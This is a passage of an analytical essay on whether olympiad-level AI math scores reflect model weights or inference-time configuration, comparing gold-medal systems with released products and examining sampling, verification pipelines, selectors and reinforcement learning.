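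In its launch post, Google distinguished the gold model, which takes hours to reason about complex problems, from the public one, which is faster and reached bronze level on the 2025 olympiad in internal tests. Google said it would give the gold model, which it called "the official version", to a small group of mathematicians and academics, but this gave the public no way to check the gold result.

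Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, reports the internal result as 61%, compared with 83% for the gold system. A whole-number score out of 42 cannot round to 61%, so the figure is probably an average over several runs. It equals between 25 and 26 points, about nine short of gold.

A single olympiad paper is a small sample, but Google also tested both versions on its own olympiad-style benchmarks. Luong and colleagues report the results:

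| Problems | Gold system | Public Deep Think | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 basic proofs | 89.0% | 83.8% | 5.2 |
| 400 short-answer problems | 80.0% | 71.8% | 8.2 |
| Advanced proofs: USAMO 2025 | 69.0% | 52.4% | 16.6 |
| Advanced proofs: 18 new problems | 61.1% | 31.7% | 29.4 |
| Advanced proofs: IMO 2024, altered | 76.2% | 40.5% | 35.7 |

The two versions score nearly the same on easy proofs, but the gold system scores up to twice as high on hard ones. The gap is also uneven on short-answer problems, where the gold system answered 33 more correctly, including 20 in combinatorics and one in number theory.

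More compute could produce this pattern, because it helps little on problems that a model nearly always solves. Different weights could also produce it. Google gave the gold system extra training on theorem-proving data, which should help more with difficult proofs than with short answers, and the gold system's lead was larger on difficult proofs. The public version can also run code and search the web in the app, which should help it. The word "variation" is consistent with the same weights using less compute, or with different weights.

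A test by Epoch AI provides weak evidence on this question. Epoch gave the public version two of the harder problems from the 2024 olympiad, ten times each, and it never solved either. The gold system scored 32 of 42 points on altered versions of that year's six problems. The four problems Epoch didn't use were worth 28 points in total, so the gold system must have earned at least four points on the altered versions of the other two.

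Ten failures are too few to show that the gold weights could do something the public weights couldn't. If the public version had a 10% chance of solving one of these problems on each attempt, it would have a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, yet a run with a hundred samples would almost certainly contain a correct proof. The gold system may have relied on taking many samples in this way.

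In September 2025, Google again reported a result from a different version of its model than the one subscribers had. The result was a gold-medal performance at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a competition for university teams. *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025) credits "an advanced version" of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which solved one problem that no university team had solved. Subscribers already had what the announcement calls "a lightweight version". "Lightweight" could mean a smaller model or less thinking time, and the announcement doesn't specify which.

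### What became of the gold-winning models

OpenAI was blunter about its own system. Alexander Wei ruled out a release for several months and said, in the thread that Willison reproduced, that the olympiad model was not the forthcoming GPT-5. Google's researchers showed how large the difference was when they tested GPT-5 in September. It scored 20.0% on the advanced proofs, compared with 65.7% for Google's gold system.

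Neither company appears to have sold public access to the exact model that won gold since then, and both have moved on to newer models. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports gold-medal performance on the 2025 olympiad for an updated Deep Think, but the problems had been public for months by then, so the result is less impressive than it would have been in July 2025. According to *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, the public leaderboard for Google's advanced proofs listed Gemini 3 Deep Think at 76.7% in March 2026, 11 points above the 2025 gold system.

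The olympiad headline was a good forecast of the products Google would eventually offer, but the public hasn't tested it as a claim about the weights used in the exam. A successor that does as well or better shows that Google could build such a model again. It doesn't show how much of the original 35 points came from the weights and how much from hours of parallel thinking.

### What would settle the question

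A decisive test would run one identified set of weights on the same tasks in both the headline configuration and the one on sale. For o3, OpenAI would run o3-preview at the released model's medium effort, and released o3 with 6 and with 1,024 samples, filling the two empty cells in the table above.

Outsiders could approximately fill one of those cells. Anyone with access to the released o3 can sample six answers to each public ARC task and submit the two most common grids, and ARC Prize could do the same with its semi-private set. At medium effort, o3 cost $2.52 per task on ARC-AGI-2. If ARC-AGI-1 tasks cost no more than that, six runs of a hundred tasks would cost at most about $1,500. This method of choosing answers might differ from OpenAI's, but the result would show how much of the gap a customer could close by paying more.

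Google is in a better position, since its researchers have already plotted the July system's accuracy against compute. They would only need to find the point on that curve that matches the compute the public Deep Think used. If the July system scored about 38% on the advanced proofs with that much compute, the public "variation" probably differed only in having a smaller compute budget. A much higher score would mean that the public version's weights were worse.

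The closest thing to such a test on a current model is ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). ARC-AGI-3 is a newer benchmark in which a model has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it selects, and it scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000. With the other scaffold, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9% at a cost of $19,000.

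The effort settings also differed, but the higher score came from the lower setting, so extra effort is unlikely to explain the gain. If the weights were the same, changing the scaffold raised the score by about 37 points and lowered the cost. That gain is larger than the drop from o3-preview's cheaper run to released o3 at medium effort.

A product name does not identify a set of weights, so that "if" remains. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), the scaffold and the run. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) tracks OpenAI's revisions over two days to the figures in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra. The post includes a disclaimer that scores are "the maximum at any effort".

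Between versions of the post, the cybersecurity test score for one older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI then said it was looking into changing the figure back, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

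## How much can be added without changing the weights?

Outsiders can't rerun the headline systems, but they can change the configuration of models that are sold commercially or free to download. Several groups have done this on olympiad problems since July 2025. One raised a model's score by more than 60 percentage points without changing its weights, while another used more than a billion extra tokens during an olympiad and gained no points.

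### Thirty-two proofs and a knockout tournament

Balunovic and colleagues, who run MathArena, tested six publicly available models on the 2025 IMO. For each submission, a model wrote 32 proofs and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament, and the winning proof was submitted. Writing 32 proofs and making 31 comparisons took at least 63 calls to the model. The team repeated this procedure four times per problem, and two human judges independently graded every winning proof.

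| Model | Average score (of 42) | Cost of one run of six problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 16.0 | $53.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | $107.99 |
| o3, high effort | 7.0 | $55.83 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 6.0 | $25.84 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | $131.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 2.9 | $14.88 |

A bronze medal required 19 points, so none of the six would have won one. Even with 32 attempts at each problem, the o3 that OpenAI sold earned a fifth of the points that the company's experimental model earned on the same problems.

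Without the tournament, the scores would probably have been much lower. One judge looked at some of the raw proofs, found many very weak, and estimated that unfiltered answers would have scored below 10%, or about 4 points. If that is right, selection alone multiplied GPT-5's score by about four. But the judge looked only briefly, and the team did not report grades for individual proofs. The same judge noticed that some discarded proofs read more coherently than the winners but contained more factual errors, which suggests that the tournament selected for correctness over polish.

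A knockout can easily eliminate a correct proof, though. Suppose only one of the 32 proofs is correct, and the model prefers a correct proof to a wrong one with probability q. The correct proof has to win five rounds, so it survives with probability q⁵, which is 33% for q = 0.8 and 59% for q = 0.9. A tournament also can't repair proofs, so if all 32 have a gap, the winner has one too.

### A loop of checking and repair

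Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built a program that repairs proofs instead of only choosing among them, and describe it in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. One model plays every role:

1. The model writes a solution. The prompt stresses rigour and asks for partial results if the model can't find a complete proof.
2. The model receives its own solution and tries to improve it.
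3. The model checks the solution step by step and writes a bug report. The report separates critical errors, which break the proof, from justification gaps, where the argument is incomplete.
4. Optionally, the model reviews the bug report and removes complaints about things that aren't errors.
5. The model corrects the solution using the report, and the program goes back to step 3.
6. The program accepts a solution that passes the check five times, and rejects one that still has critical errors or major gaps after many rounds.

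The second step matters because Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens for thinking before it answers, and proving even a trivial fact may take a few thousand. Huang and Yang found that the first step almost always used all of these tokens and produced poor solutions. The second step gives the model up to 32,768 more tokens to work on its draft, as does each later correction.

Extra samples can't replace consecutive attempts that build on each other. If a proof takes 60,000 tokens to find, 32 separate attempts that each stop at 32,768 tokens will probably all fail, while two consecutive attempts might succeed.

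With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5, the pipeline solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Huang and Yang describe this as about 85.7% accuracy, but five of six problems, or 35 of 42 points, is 83.3%. Reaching 85.7% would take 36 points, including one for problem 6. That point is hard to justify because, as Epoch AI notes, MathArena's marking scheme gave it for a construction that reaches the right answer. The Gemini attempt that Huang and Yang describe reached only the obvious but wrong answer of 4,048.

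The paper compares its result with MathArena's tournament scores, giving 31.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 38.1% for GPT-5 and 21.4% for Grok 4. The first two match MathArena's table, but the table lists 5.0 points out of 42 for Grok 4, which is 11.9%.

### The pipeline in other hands

There are good reasons to be cautious about the five solved problems. Huang and Yang judged the proofs themselves, although they published them in full for others to check. They also set no fixed number of runs, writing only that they ran the procedure "some number of times". With enough runs, at least one will probably produce a correct proof even if most fail, so it matters whether the five automatic checks or a human reader decided which run to publish. Epoch AI pointed out in August 2025 that the result was neither preregistered nor independently verified.

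The prompts were also written for this kind of contest. The checking prompt, for example, tells the model to act as an IMO grader. In their first experiments, Huang and Yang gave Gemini hints to try induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry on problem 2. When they later removed the hints and changed nothing else, Gemini still solved both problems but had to use more compute to find the approaches itself.

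MathArena partly answered these objections by running the public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students (IMC), which took place after the code's release. The pipeline scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 human participants, while the base model scored 57.7%, enough for 92nd. This time the pipeline's developers did not grade the answers, and they could not have adjusted their prompts to the problems.

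Google's researchers were less successful with it. Luong and colleagues ran the same pipeline with the same model on their ProofBench problems and had human experts grade the proofs. Putting all these results together shows how uneven the gain is:

| Problems | Gemini 2.5 Pro | With the pipeline | Share of missing points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMC 2025 | 57.7% | 94.5% | 87% |
| ProofBench, 30 basic problems | 55.2% | 69.5% | 32% |
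| USAMO 2025 | 33.3% | 52.4% | 29% |
| IMO 2024, altered | 7.1% | 19.1% | 13% |
| 18 new problems | 15.9% | 17.5% | 2% |
| IMO 2025, authors' own grading | 31.6% (best of 32) | 83.3% | 76% |

The pipeline gained two points out of a possible 126 on the 18 new problems, but 13 on the twelve advanced problems taken or adapted from earlier contests. Luong and colleagues suspect that some models overfit to public contest problems. Greater difficulty may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it, because Google's own gold-medal system scored nearly as well on the new problems as on the USAMO.

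In general, the pipeline helped most where the base model already earned about half the points. The IMO 2025 result is an exception, and it is also the only row that the pipeline's developers graded. They may have used more runs, and the five solved problems were unusually easy for an IMO. The independent results are still a better guide to what the pipeline usually adds.

The pipeline's weak point is its checker. Huang and Yang had no measurements of how well it worked, but they had the impression that it seldom missed a critical error. Dang and colleagues report that in Google's test the checker gave perfect marks five times in a row to answers for 28 of the 30 advanced problems, and most of those answers were completely wrong.

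Dang and colleagues traced this to a loophole in the checking prompt. When they ran the pipeline themselves, it accepted one answer explicitly marked as incomplete. This probably happened because the first prompt calls for rigorous partial results and the checking prompt covers whether every step is justified, so a flawless proof of half the problem can pass.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and a smaller model

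The Chinese company DeepSeek went further by training a model to check proofs, then publishing its weights and search procedure. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the training was necessary because an earlier version, when asked to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, tended to declare the proof correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws. DeepSeek therefore rewarded the model for admitting errors in its own proofs as well as for writing good ones.

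The full search starts with 64 proofs of a problem and checks each one 64 times. The model then writes eight revisions of each of the 64 proofs with the best average marks, basing each revision on a different critique, which gives 512 revised proofs per round. The search stops after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passes all 64 checks. Dang and colleagues put the maximum at about 64,000 calls per problem, which is 64 × 64 × 16. Checking all 512 revised proofs 64 times would require several times as many calls.

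With this search, the model solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and scored 73.8% on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts graded the proofs. All three contests had taken place months before the model's release, so its training data may have included some of the problems.

Shao and colleagues report contest scores only for the full search, so they don't show how many points the search added. They also ran a smaller experiment on 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO. The model made 32 separate attempts at each problem and could revise each proof up to seven times. The average quality of the final proofs rose substantially with more revisions, and the proofs the model rated highest were much better than average. But DeepSeek's own checker graded the proofs, so any error it tends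 to overlook would inflate these gains.

Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, do give contest scores with and without extra inference compute. They trained SU-01, a model with 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), and then ran it in a loop modelled on Huang and Yang's:

| Problems | SU-01 answering directly | SU-01 with the loop |
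|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 21 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| USAMO 2026 | 15 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| ProofBench, all 60 problems | 57.6% | 70.2% |

The loop took SU-01 from bronze to gold on both contests. SU-01's score rose from 1 to 7 on two IMO problems and from 0 to 7 on two USAMO problems, so the loop did more than tidy up nearly finished proofs. On two other IMO problems, the score rose only from 6 to 7.

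The contest gains are approximate, because an automatic grader marked the direct answers and human experts marked the ones from the loop. SU-01's training had also included repairing its own failed proofs, so the same loop might do less for a model without that training.

### Scores against compute

Like o3-preview's, each of these comparisons has two data points. NVIDIA's *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides something closer to a curve. It reports tests of several versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model on 30 olympiad-style problems. In the first round, a model wrote 128 proofs for each problem and checked them. In each later round, it wrote 128 revised proofs based on the best earlier ones and the criticisms of them. It stopped when its checks unanimously accepted a proof.

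| Rounds of search | Ordinary release | Version with extra reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 47 |
| 2 | 72 | 82 |
| 4 | 114 | 137 |
| 6 | 142 | 151 |
| 8 | 145 | 152 |

The scores are out of 210 and count only problems on which the model accepted one of its own proofs. A jury of three models from other companies graded those proofs. The weights don't change within each column, yet the ordinary release scored more than four times as many points after eight rounds as after one.

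The curve climbs steadily partly because of how the team chose the problems. It used a preliminary run of the ordinary release to find problems of varied difficulty. Of the 30 it chose, that run had first solved ten between rounds 3 and 8 and had never solved another ten. The experiment shows that later rounds can solve problems that the first round can't, but the curve would have risen almost at once and then flattened on an easier set, and it might hardly have risen on a harder one.

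The same experiments show that it matters how the compute is spent. Moshkov and colleagues doubled the number of first-round attempts by the version with extra reinforcement learning, from 128 to 256 per problem. Its score, now counting the best-ranked proof for every problem, rose only from 135 to 139. After eight rounds of revision, the same version scored 180. Eight rounds involve at most eight times as many attempts, or three doublings, so revision added about 15 points per doubling and extra first attempts added four. (This comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different numbers of checks.)

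Using different weights also helped more than taking extra samples. Adding 64 attempts from a third version of the model, fine-tuned on written-out proofs, raised the score from 135 to 159 and used about as many tokens as the second 128 attempts. In the first round, the fine-tuned version solved five problems that the other version missed, and doubling the other version's attempts solved only one of those five. Some failures that seem to come from too few samples therefore come from the weights, at least for first attempts.

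*OProver* (2026) studies the same trade-off for proofs in the formal language Lean. It defines the budget as the number of revision rounds times the number of samples per round. With the weights fixed, increasing the budget kept improving results, but each doubling helped less than the one before. For a fixed budget, more revision rounds kept improving results on four of its benchmarks, where a single chain already had a fair chance of success. Lean catches every mistake in a proof, so a poor checker can't explain the diminishing returns.

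### When more compute gave nothing

DeepSeek's search, SU-01's loop, and Huang and Yang's pipeline all failed to solve Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO. MathArena tested six models on the same problem, grading four tournament-winning proofs from each, and all 24 scored zero.

The failed proofs help explain why. In Huang and Yang's pipeline, Gemini settled on 4,048 and then tried to prove that no smaller number of tiles would do. It assumed that each tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares, but a tile can span several rows whose uncovered squares are in different columns. Since 4,048 is not the minimum, further rounds of repair can't make the proof valid. The model has to abandon the answer, and feedback requesting better justification of each step may never lead it to do so.

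SU-01 made a different mistake on problem 6, rearranging the columns of the grid in a way that changes the problem. Moshkov and colleagues found an error of the same kind in a proof their system accepted during development. Adding more checks doesn't help when they all miss the same error. Three versions of the model had checked this proof eight times each, and it got full marks all 24 times, even though a counterexample shows that its answer is wrong.

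NVIDIA's system also shows how long a search can run without any gain. It officially entered the 2026 IMO with three versions of the model working together, and graders gave it 30 points, one more than the gold cutoff. Within 100 minutes, it had used 707 million tokens and found all six of the proofs it submitted. It then used another 1.6 billion tokens, for a total of 2.31 billion, without gaining any points. More than half of the total went on problems 3 and 6, for which it received one point each.

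The team let the search on problem 6 continue after the deadline. After nearly eight and a half hours, it produced a new proof, which independent mathematicians gave 4 of the 7 points. The result on problem 3 did not improve. During the contest, the two searches would have looked equally hopeless, so a plateau is weak evidence that the weights have reached their limit.

Changing the scaffold can also end a plateau. In *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), the weaker models failed problem 3 of the 2026 IMO in all 18 runs, across two scaffolds. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) later reported solutions to all six problems with Kimi K3, a Chinese model with public weights, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its scaffold reviews earlier attempts, keeps shared notes and verifies the results. However, it worked on formal versions of the problems, which can be checked far more reliably than proofs written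 in ordinary prose.

### A better design on the same budget

A more elaborate scaffold usually uses more compute, which makes it hard to tell whether the design or the extra compute improved the result. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, the Chinese model GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 on the 2026 IMO in its developer's own coding agent, below the gold cutoff, and 32.0 in AutoFyn, above it. But the two scaffolds differed in running time, tools, access to stored information and number of agents, and the report does not separate their effects.

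Dang and colleagues did separate them. They start from a failure they call a "cognitive well", in which a wrong proof is repeatedly criticized and revised until the checker can no longer find a serious error, though the proof is still wrong. The checker usually has the same weights as the solver, so it readily accepts the same arguments.

Their remedy is to test doubtful claims separately from the proof that makes them look plausible. When the solver gets stuck, the program prompts the model to list the unproved claims its best attempts depend on. It then gives each claim to a new copy of the model to prove as a separate problem, and gives the claim's negation to another copy. Any proof that either copy finds is saved in a shared memory for the next round. A proof of the negation shows that the solver should give up the approach that relied on the claim, which ordinary criticism often fails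 to show.

To test whether this step mattered, Dang and colleagues removed it and let the remaining loop of solving and checking use up to about 2.1 million tokens on every problem, as many as the full pipeline used on its hardest one. The loop alone scored 34.3% on ProofBench's advanced problems, compared with 55% for the full pipeline. Both used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so neither different weights nor a larger budget can explain the 21-point difference.

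Including the earlier tests, there are now four results for this model on the same 30 problems:

| Configuration of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Score |
|---|---|
| One answer | 17.6% |
| Huang and Yang's pipeline | 24.8% |
| Dang and colleagues' loop, without separate claims | 34.3% |
| Dang and colleagues' full pipeline | 55% |

Google's human experts graded the first two, while Dang and colleagues relied mainly on an automatic grader, so small differences in score mean little. The large ones are probably real. Dang and colleagues also had experts grade a full run with this model, and their pipeline again scored more than twice as high as Huang and Yang's, on about a tenth of the budget.

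The wording of the prompt seems to have contributed little. On easier problems, Dang and colleagues' prompt for writing solutions scored an average of 5.10 out of 7, compared with 4.92 for Huang and Yang's. The main improvement came from what the program did with the solutions afterwards.

### How much of this was in the weights?

These experiments firmly support the weak form of the weights reading, which is that some configuration can get a high score from the same weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no further training between scoring 17.6% and scoring 55%, so any mathematical knowledge the second score required was either already in the weights or followed from what the model worked out during the run.

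These results count against the strong form of the claim, that quite different scaffolds should bring the same weights to about the same score. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores span 37 points, and more compute doesn't reliably raise the lower scores to match the higher ones. A score obtained with a scaffold is therefore a minimum for what the weights can do. A better scaffold might raise it, as happened twice within a year for this model.

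It would be wrong to give the scaffold all the credit, however. If it did most of the work, different models should score about the same in the same scaffold, and they don't:

| Model | One answer | In Dang and colleagues' pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.6% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.2% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8% | 85.7% |

The three models score within nine points of one another when they answer once, but their scores span 31 points in the pipeline. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the lowest single-answer score yet overtakes Gemini 2.5 Pro in the pipeline, so the pipeline results could not have been predicted from the single-answer scores alone. The weights evidently differ in ways that single-answer scores don't measure, perhaps in how well the model can use criticism or recognise a false claim.

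The results also make it more plausible that configuration accounts for much of Google's lead in 2025. Its gold-medal system scored 65.7% on these 30 problems, 48 points more than a single answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dang and colleagues' pipeline closed 37 of those points with no additional training, so a large gap between an experimental system and a product is not, by itself, evidence of better weights. The pipeline's score doesn't show how Google's system achieved its own, however, because Google also trained its model further and the pipeline came out half a year later.

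The gap can also disappear as models improve. On the 2026 IMO, GPT-5.6 Sol gained only two points from AutoFyn. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems with Anthropic's own coding agent and also with AutoFyn, so AutoFyn could not improve its score.

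## Does picking the right answer count as the model's own ability?

On the weights reading, a score that takes thousands of samples still shows what the weights can do. The main objection is that, with enough samples, almost any weights can produce almost any answer. A language model gives nearly every possible text a nonzero probability, so pass@k approaches 1 for nearly any answer as k grows. The claim that the weights can produce an answer therefore means almost nothing without a limit on the number of samples and a way to identify the right one.

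### One success in ten thousand attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, so that p = 0.0001.

| Samples | Chance that at least one is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 32 | 0.3% |
| 1,024 | 9.7% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

The model's weights are the same in every row. Among 46,000 samples, about five answers will be right and 45,995 wrong, and a checker has to find the five. If it accepted every right answer and only 1% of the wrong ones, it would still pass about 460 wrong answers, so an accepted answer would be right about 1% of the time. For accepted answers to be right nine times in ten, the checker could pass only one wrong answer in 90,000. It would be strange to credit the model alone for a result that depends on such an accurate checker.

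How much the objection matters at a practical number of samples depends on how easy the answer is to guess. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. A small open model solved every problem at least once when given 8,192 tries at each. This is unimpressive, because blind guessing among 30 values succeeds within 100 tries about 97% of the time.

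Guessing can't explain o3-preview's score in the same way, because there are far too many ways to fill in an ARC grid for 1,024 samples to cover. Programs are also hard to guess. In *Large Language Monkeys*, the Pythia models, an older open family, solved none of the competitive programming problems tested, even with 10,000 attempts at each. On mathematics problems with short answers, one of the smallest Pythia models went from 0.27% with one attempt at each to 57% with 10,000, and some of that rise was probably luck. So pass@k can show a real limit when the answer is hard to guess and k is modest.

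That still leaves the problem of finding the right sample. A defender of the weights reading can reply that the ability has two parts: producing a right answer within a stated number of attempts, and recognising it. Mathematicians also discard many bad ideas before they reach a proof, and we don't count that against the proof. When OpenAI's system returned "no answer" on problem 6, it may have recognised that it had not produced a right answer. If the weights can both produce and recognise a right answer, it seems fair to say that they can solve the problem.

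### Four ways to choose

Whether the weights do both jobs depends on the selector.

| Selector | What it adds | Whose result is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among samples | A count of identical answers | The weights' |
| Same model as judge | Instructions for judging | Almost entirely the weights' |
| Separately trained checker | Knowledge from its own training | Shared with the checker |
| Person or answer key | Skill at spotting the right answer, or the answer itself | The weights' only for producing it |

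A vote is the easiest case to judge, because the program that counts the answers has no information about the problem and only picks the answer the model produced most often. If OpenAI chose o3-preview's grids by vote, the 88% score reflects the model's own ability about as much as a score from single answers would.

When a model judges its own samples, the answers and the choice among them both come from the same weights. MathArena's tournament and the pipeline in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* both worked this way. People supplied the judging instructions and the stopping rule. General instructions on how to grade a proof seem harmless, but a warning about a common mistake on the particular problem would be a hint.

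Five independent checks that each have a 20% chance of missing an error would all miss it only about 0.03% of the time. But an AI model's checks can miss the same error for the same reason, as NVIDIA's did with a wrong proof, so Iyengar's budget-planning model for computing accounts for the correlation between repeated checks. Such shared errors make the system less reliable, but they come from the AI model's weights, just as the proof does.

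A separately trained checker has learned things that the writer's weights may not contain. One way to estimate the checker's contribution is to swap in a different one, keep the same writer, and measure how much the score changes. A proof checker like Lean has no training and can't suggest any step of a proof, but it does all the work of identifying which proofs are correct. With Lean and 46,000 attempts, the model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would almost certainly prove its theorem, assuming it can write formal proofs at that rate. Together they can prove theorems that neither could prove alone, so it is hard to see why the ability should be credited entirely to the model's weights.

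Software tests are less strict than Lean, because a wrong program can pass them. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* reports that when tests are used to pick the answer, the best number of attempts is often small.

When an answer key picks the answer, the score is just pass@k. This is easy to overlook when the key is a set of tests. *Large Language Monkeys* also reports that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with one. But the same tests selected and scored the fixes, so the selection could not be wrong. A programmer with a new bug doesn't usually have a complete test for the fix before it is written.

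When a person picks the answer, their share of the credit varies more, depending on how many candidates there are and how hard the answer is to check. Choosing the best of three drafts takes little skill, while finding the one sound proof among 10,000 would be an achievement in itself. Anyone with a calculator can check the factors of a very large number by multiplying them, so if a model finds those factors, it hardly matters who confirmed them. Olympiad proofs are much harder to check, so without knowing who or what selected the companies' answers, nobody outside can say how much of the 35 points to credit to the model's weights.

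### When a program decides to try again

We can test these intuitions with the conditional analysis of capability, under which a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds when its output is aimed at the task. With repeated sampling, "its output" could mean every sample or only the submitted answer. The one-in-10,000 model fails 9,999 of its 10,000 tries, so it lacks the ability if every sample counts. If only the submitted answer counts, it may have the ability, provided the selector is good enough.

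The analysis lets testers discard outputs that were not attempts at the task, such as refusals, but a selector discards failed attempts. If testers could use an answer key to discard every failure, all the remaining attempts would be successes and the condition would be trivial. Discarding failures seems legitimate only if the system under test does it without the key.

The same goes for repeated attempts. A rule like "draw 32 samples" gives the model no information about the problem, just as a teacher who tells a student to spend another hour on a question hasn't helped with the mathematics. "Try again until you get it right" does give information, because each rejection rules out an answer. With 30 possible answers, a model that never repeated one would reach the right answer within 30 tries without understanding the question. When the model checks and repairs its own answers, its own criticism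 prompts the next attempt, so any information in that criticism comes from the weights.

This suggests that a background condition is fair if the testers could have set it up without knowing the answer. Longer reasoning, more samples, general instructions and even Lean would pass this test, while hints written for one problem would not. But the test doesn't limit the number of samples, so it also needs a threshold for reliability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability only if the chance of success is above a set minimum, in order to exclude "lucky guesses". Researchers have to choose that minimum. Still, someone with the weights could check the claim "these weights solve 88% of the tasks with 1,024 samples and a vote", whereas they couldn't check "these weights can solve 88% of the tasks" without specifying the conditions.

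An ability that appears only when a thousand copies work together is less clearly the model's own. If the copies work independently, the group's chance of producing an answer follows from a single copy's, so there is no extra ability to explain. Copies that share results are a harder case, because a copy that can read about earlier failed attempts has an easier task than one starting from nothing.

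Even so, all the copies have the same weights, so one copy could do each copy's work in turn, given the same notes and enough time, with much the same result. No one student on Tao's team of six could do this for the team, because the students are different people. The ability of a thousand identical copies therefore looks like a disposition of the weights, even though no single chain of reasoning would show it. This stops being true if the coordinating program does some of the mathematics, or if the group mixes different weights, as NVIDIA's entry to the 2026 olympiad did.

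### Does training add ability or only make success likelier?

Since 2025, researchers have been having a similar argument about reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check. In effect, this method selects correct answers during training instead of at test time. An answer key picks out the successful samples, and training changes the weights so that similar samples become more common. Both olympiad systems were trained with reinforcement learning, so it matters whether it teaches a model anything new.

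In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models, mostly from the open Qwen2.5 family. The trained models did better on one try, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark with tens or hundreds of tries. At 128 tries on one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead of its trained version.

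During one training run, the success rate on a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries fell. On a set of AIME problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem the trained model could. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made good reasoning more likely without adding new kinds of reasoning. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, did expand the range of problems the smaller model could solve.

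They chose pass@k over best-of-n because a poor selector could miss a right answer the model had produced. That makes sense if the question is only whether the model can produce the answer, but pass@k also counts lucky guesses. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the reasoning by hand for the hardest problems the models solved. On a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the much harder AIME problems, the base model had one for five of the six clear cases. These samples are small, but they make it unlikely that the base models were mostly guessing. The code results, where guessing is nearly impossible, showed the same pattern.

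*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reaches a different conclusion about guessing. It counts a sample as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and reports that a base model often got right answers through flawed reasoning. Another model judged the reasoning, so this result also depends on a fallible selector. Both findings may be true, since a base model could produce one sound solution to a problem and dozens that reach the right answer by luck.

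Other results depend on the task and model size. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), the base model with 7 billion parameters overtook its trained version on AIME with enough samples, but the 32-billion-parameter base model never did. On logic puzzles that were probably rare in the models' earlier training data, reinforcement learning enabled both models to solve puzzles that their base versions had not. The paper also warns that pass@k is sensitive to sampling settings.

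Dragoi and colleagues proposed a different measure, the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a given fraction of its attempts. They tested a small Qwen model and several trained versions on five kinds of mathematics problem, made different from the training problems on purpose:

| Model | Solved in at least 20% of attempts | Solved in at least 80% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 14.9% | 1.1% |
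| After a standard method (GRPO) | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| After a method that preserves variety (KL-Cov) | 33.6% | 23.3% |

The untrained model solved almost nothing reliably. The paper also proves that pass@k is a weighted average, over all possible fractions, of the share of problems a model solves in at least that fraction of its attempts. The weight shifts towards the lowest fractions as k grows, so at large k it makes almost no difference to the score whether a model solves a problem 2% or 90% of the time.

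In 2026 the debate shifted to why training would narrow the range of problems a model can solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes this to problems that the base model rarely solves. Training draws a limited number of samples, so the model can settle on a wrong approach to these problems before it samples a right one.

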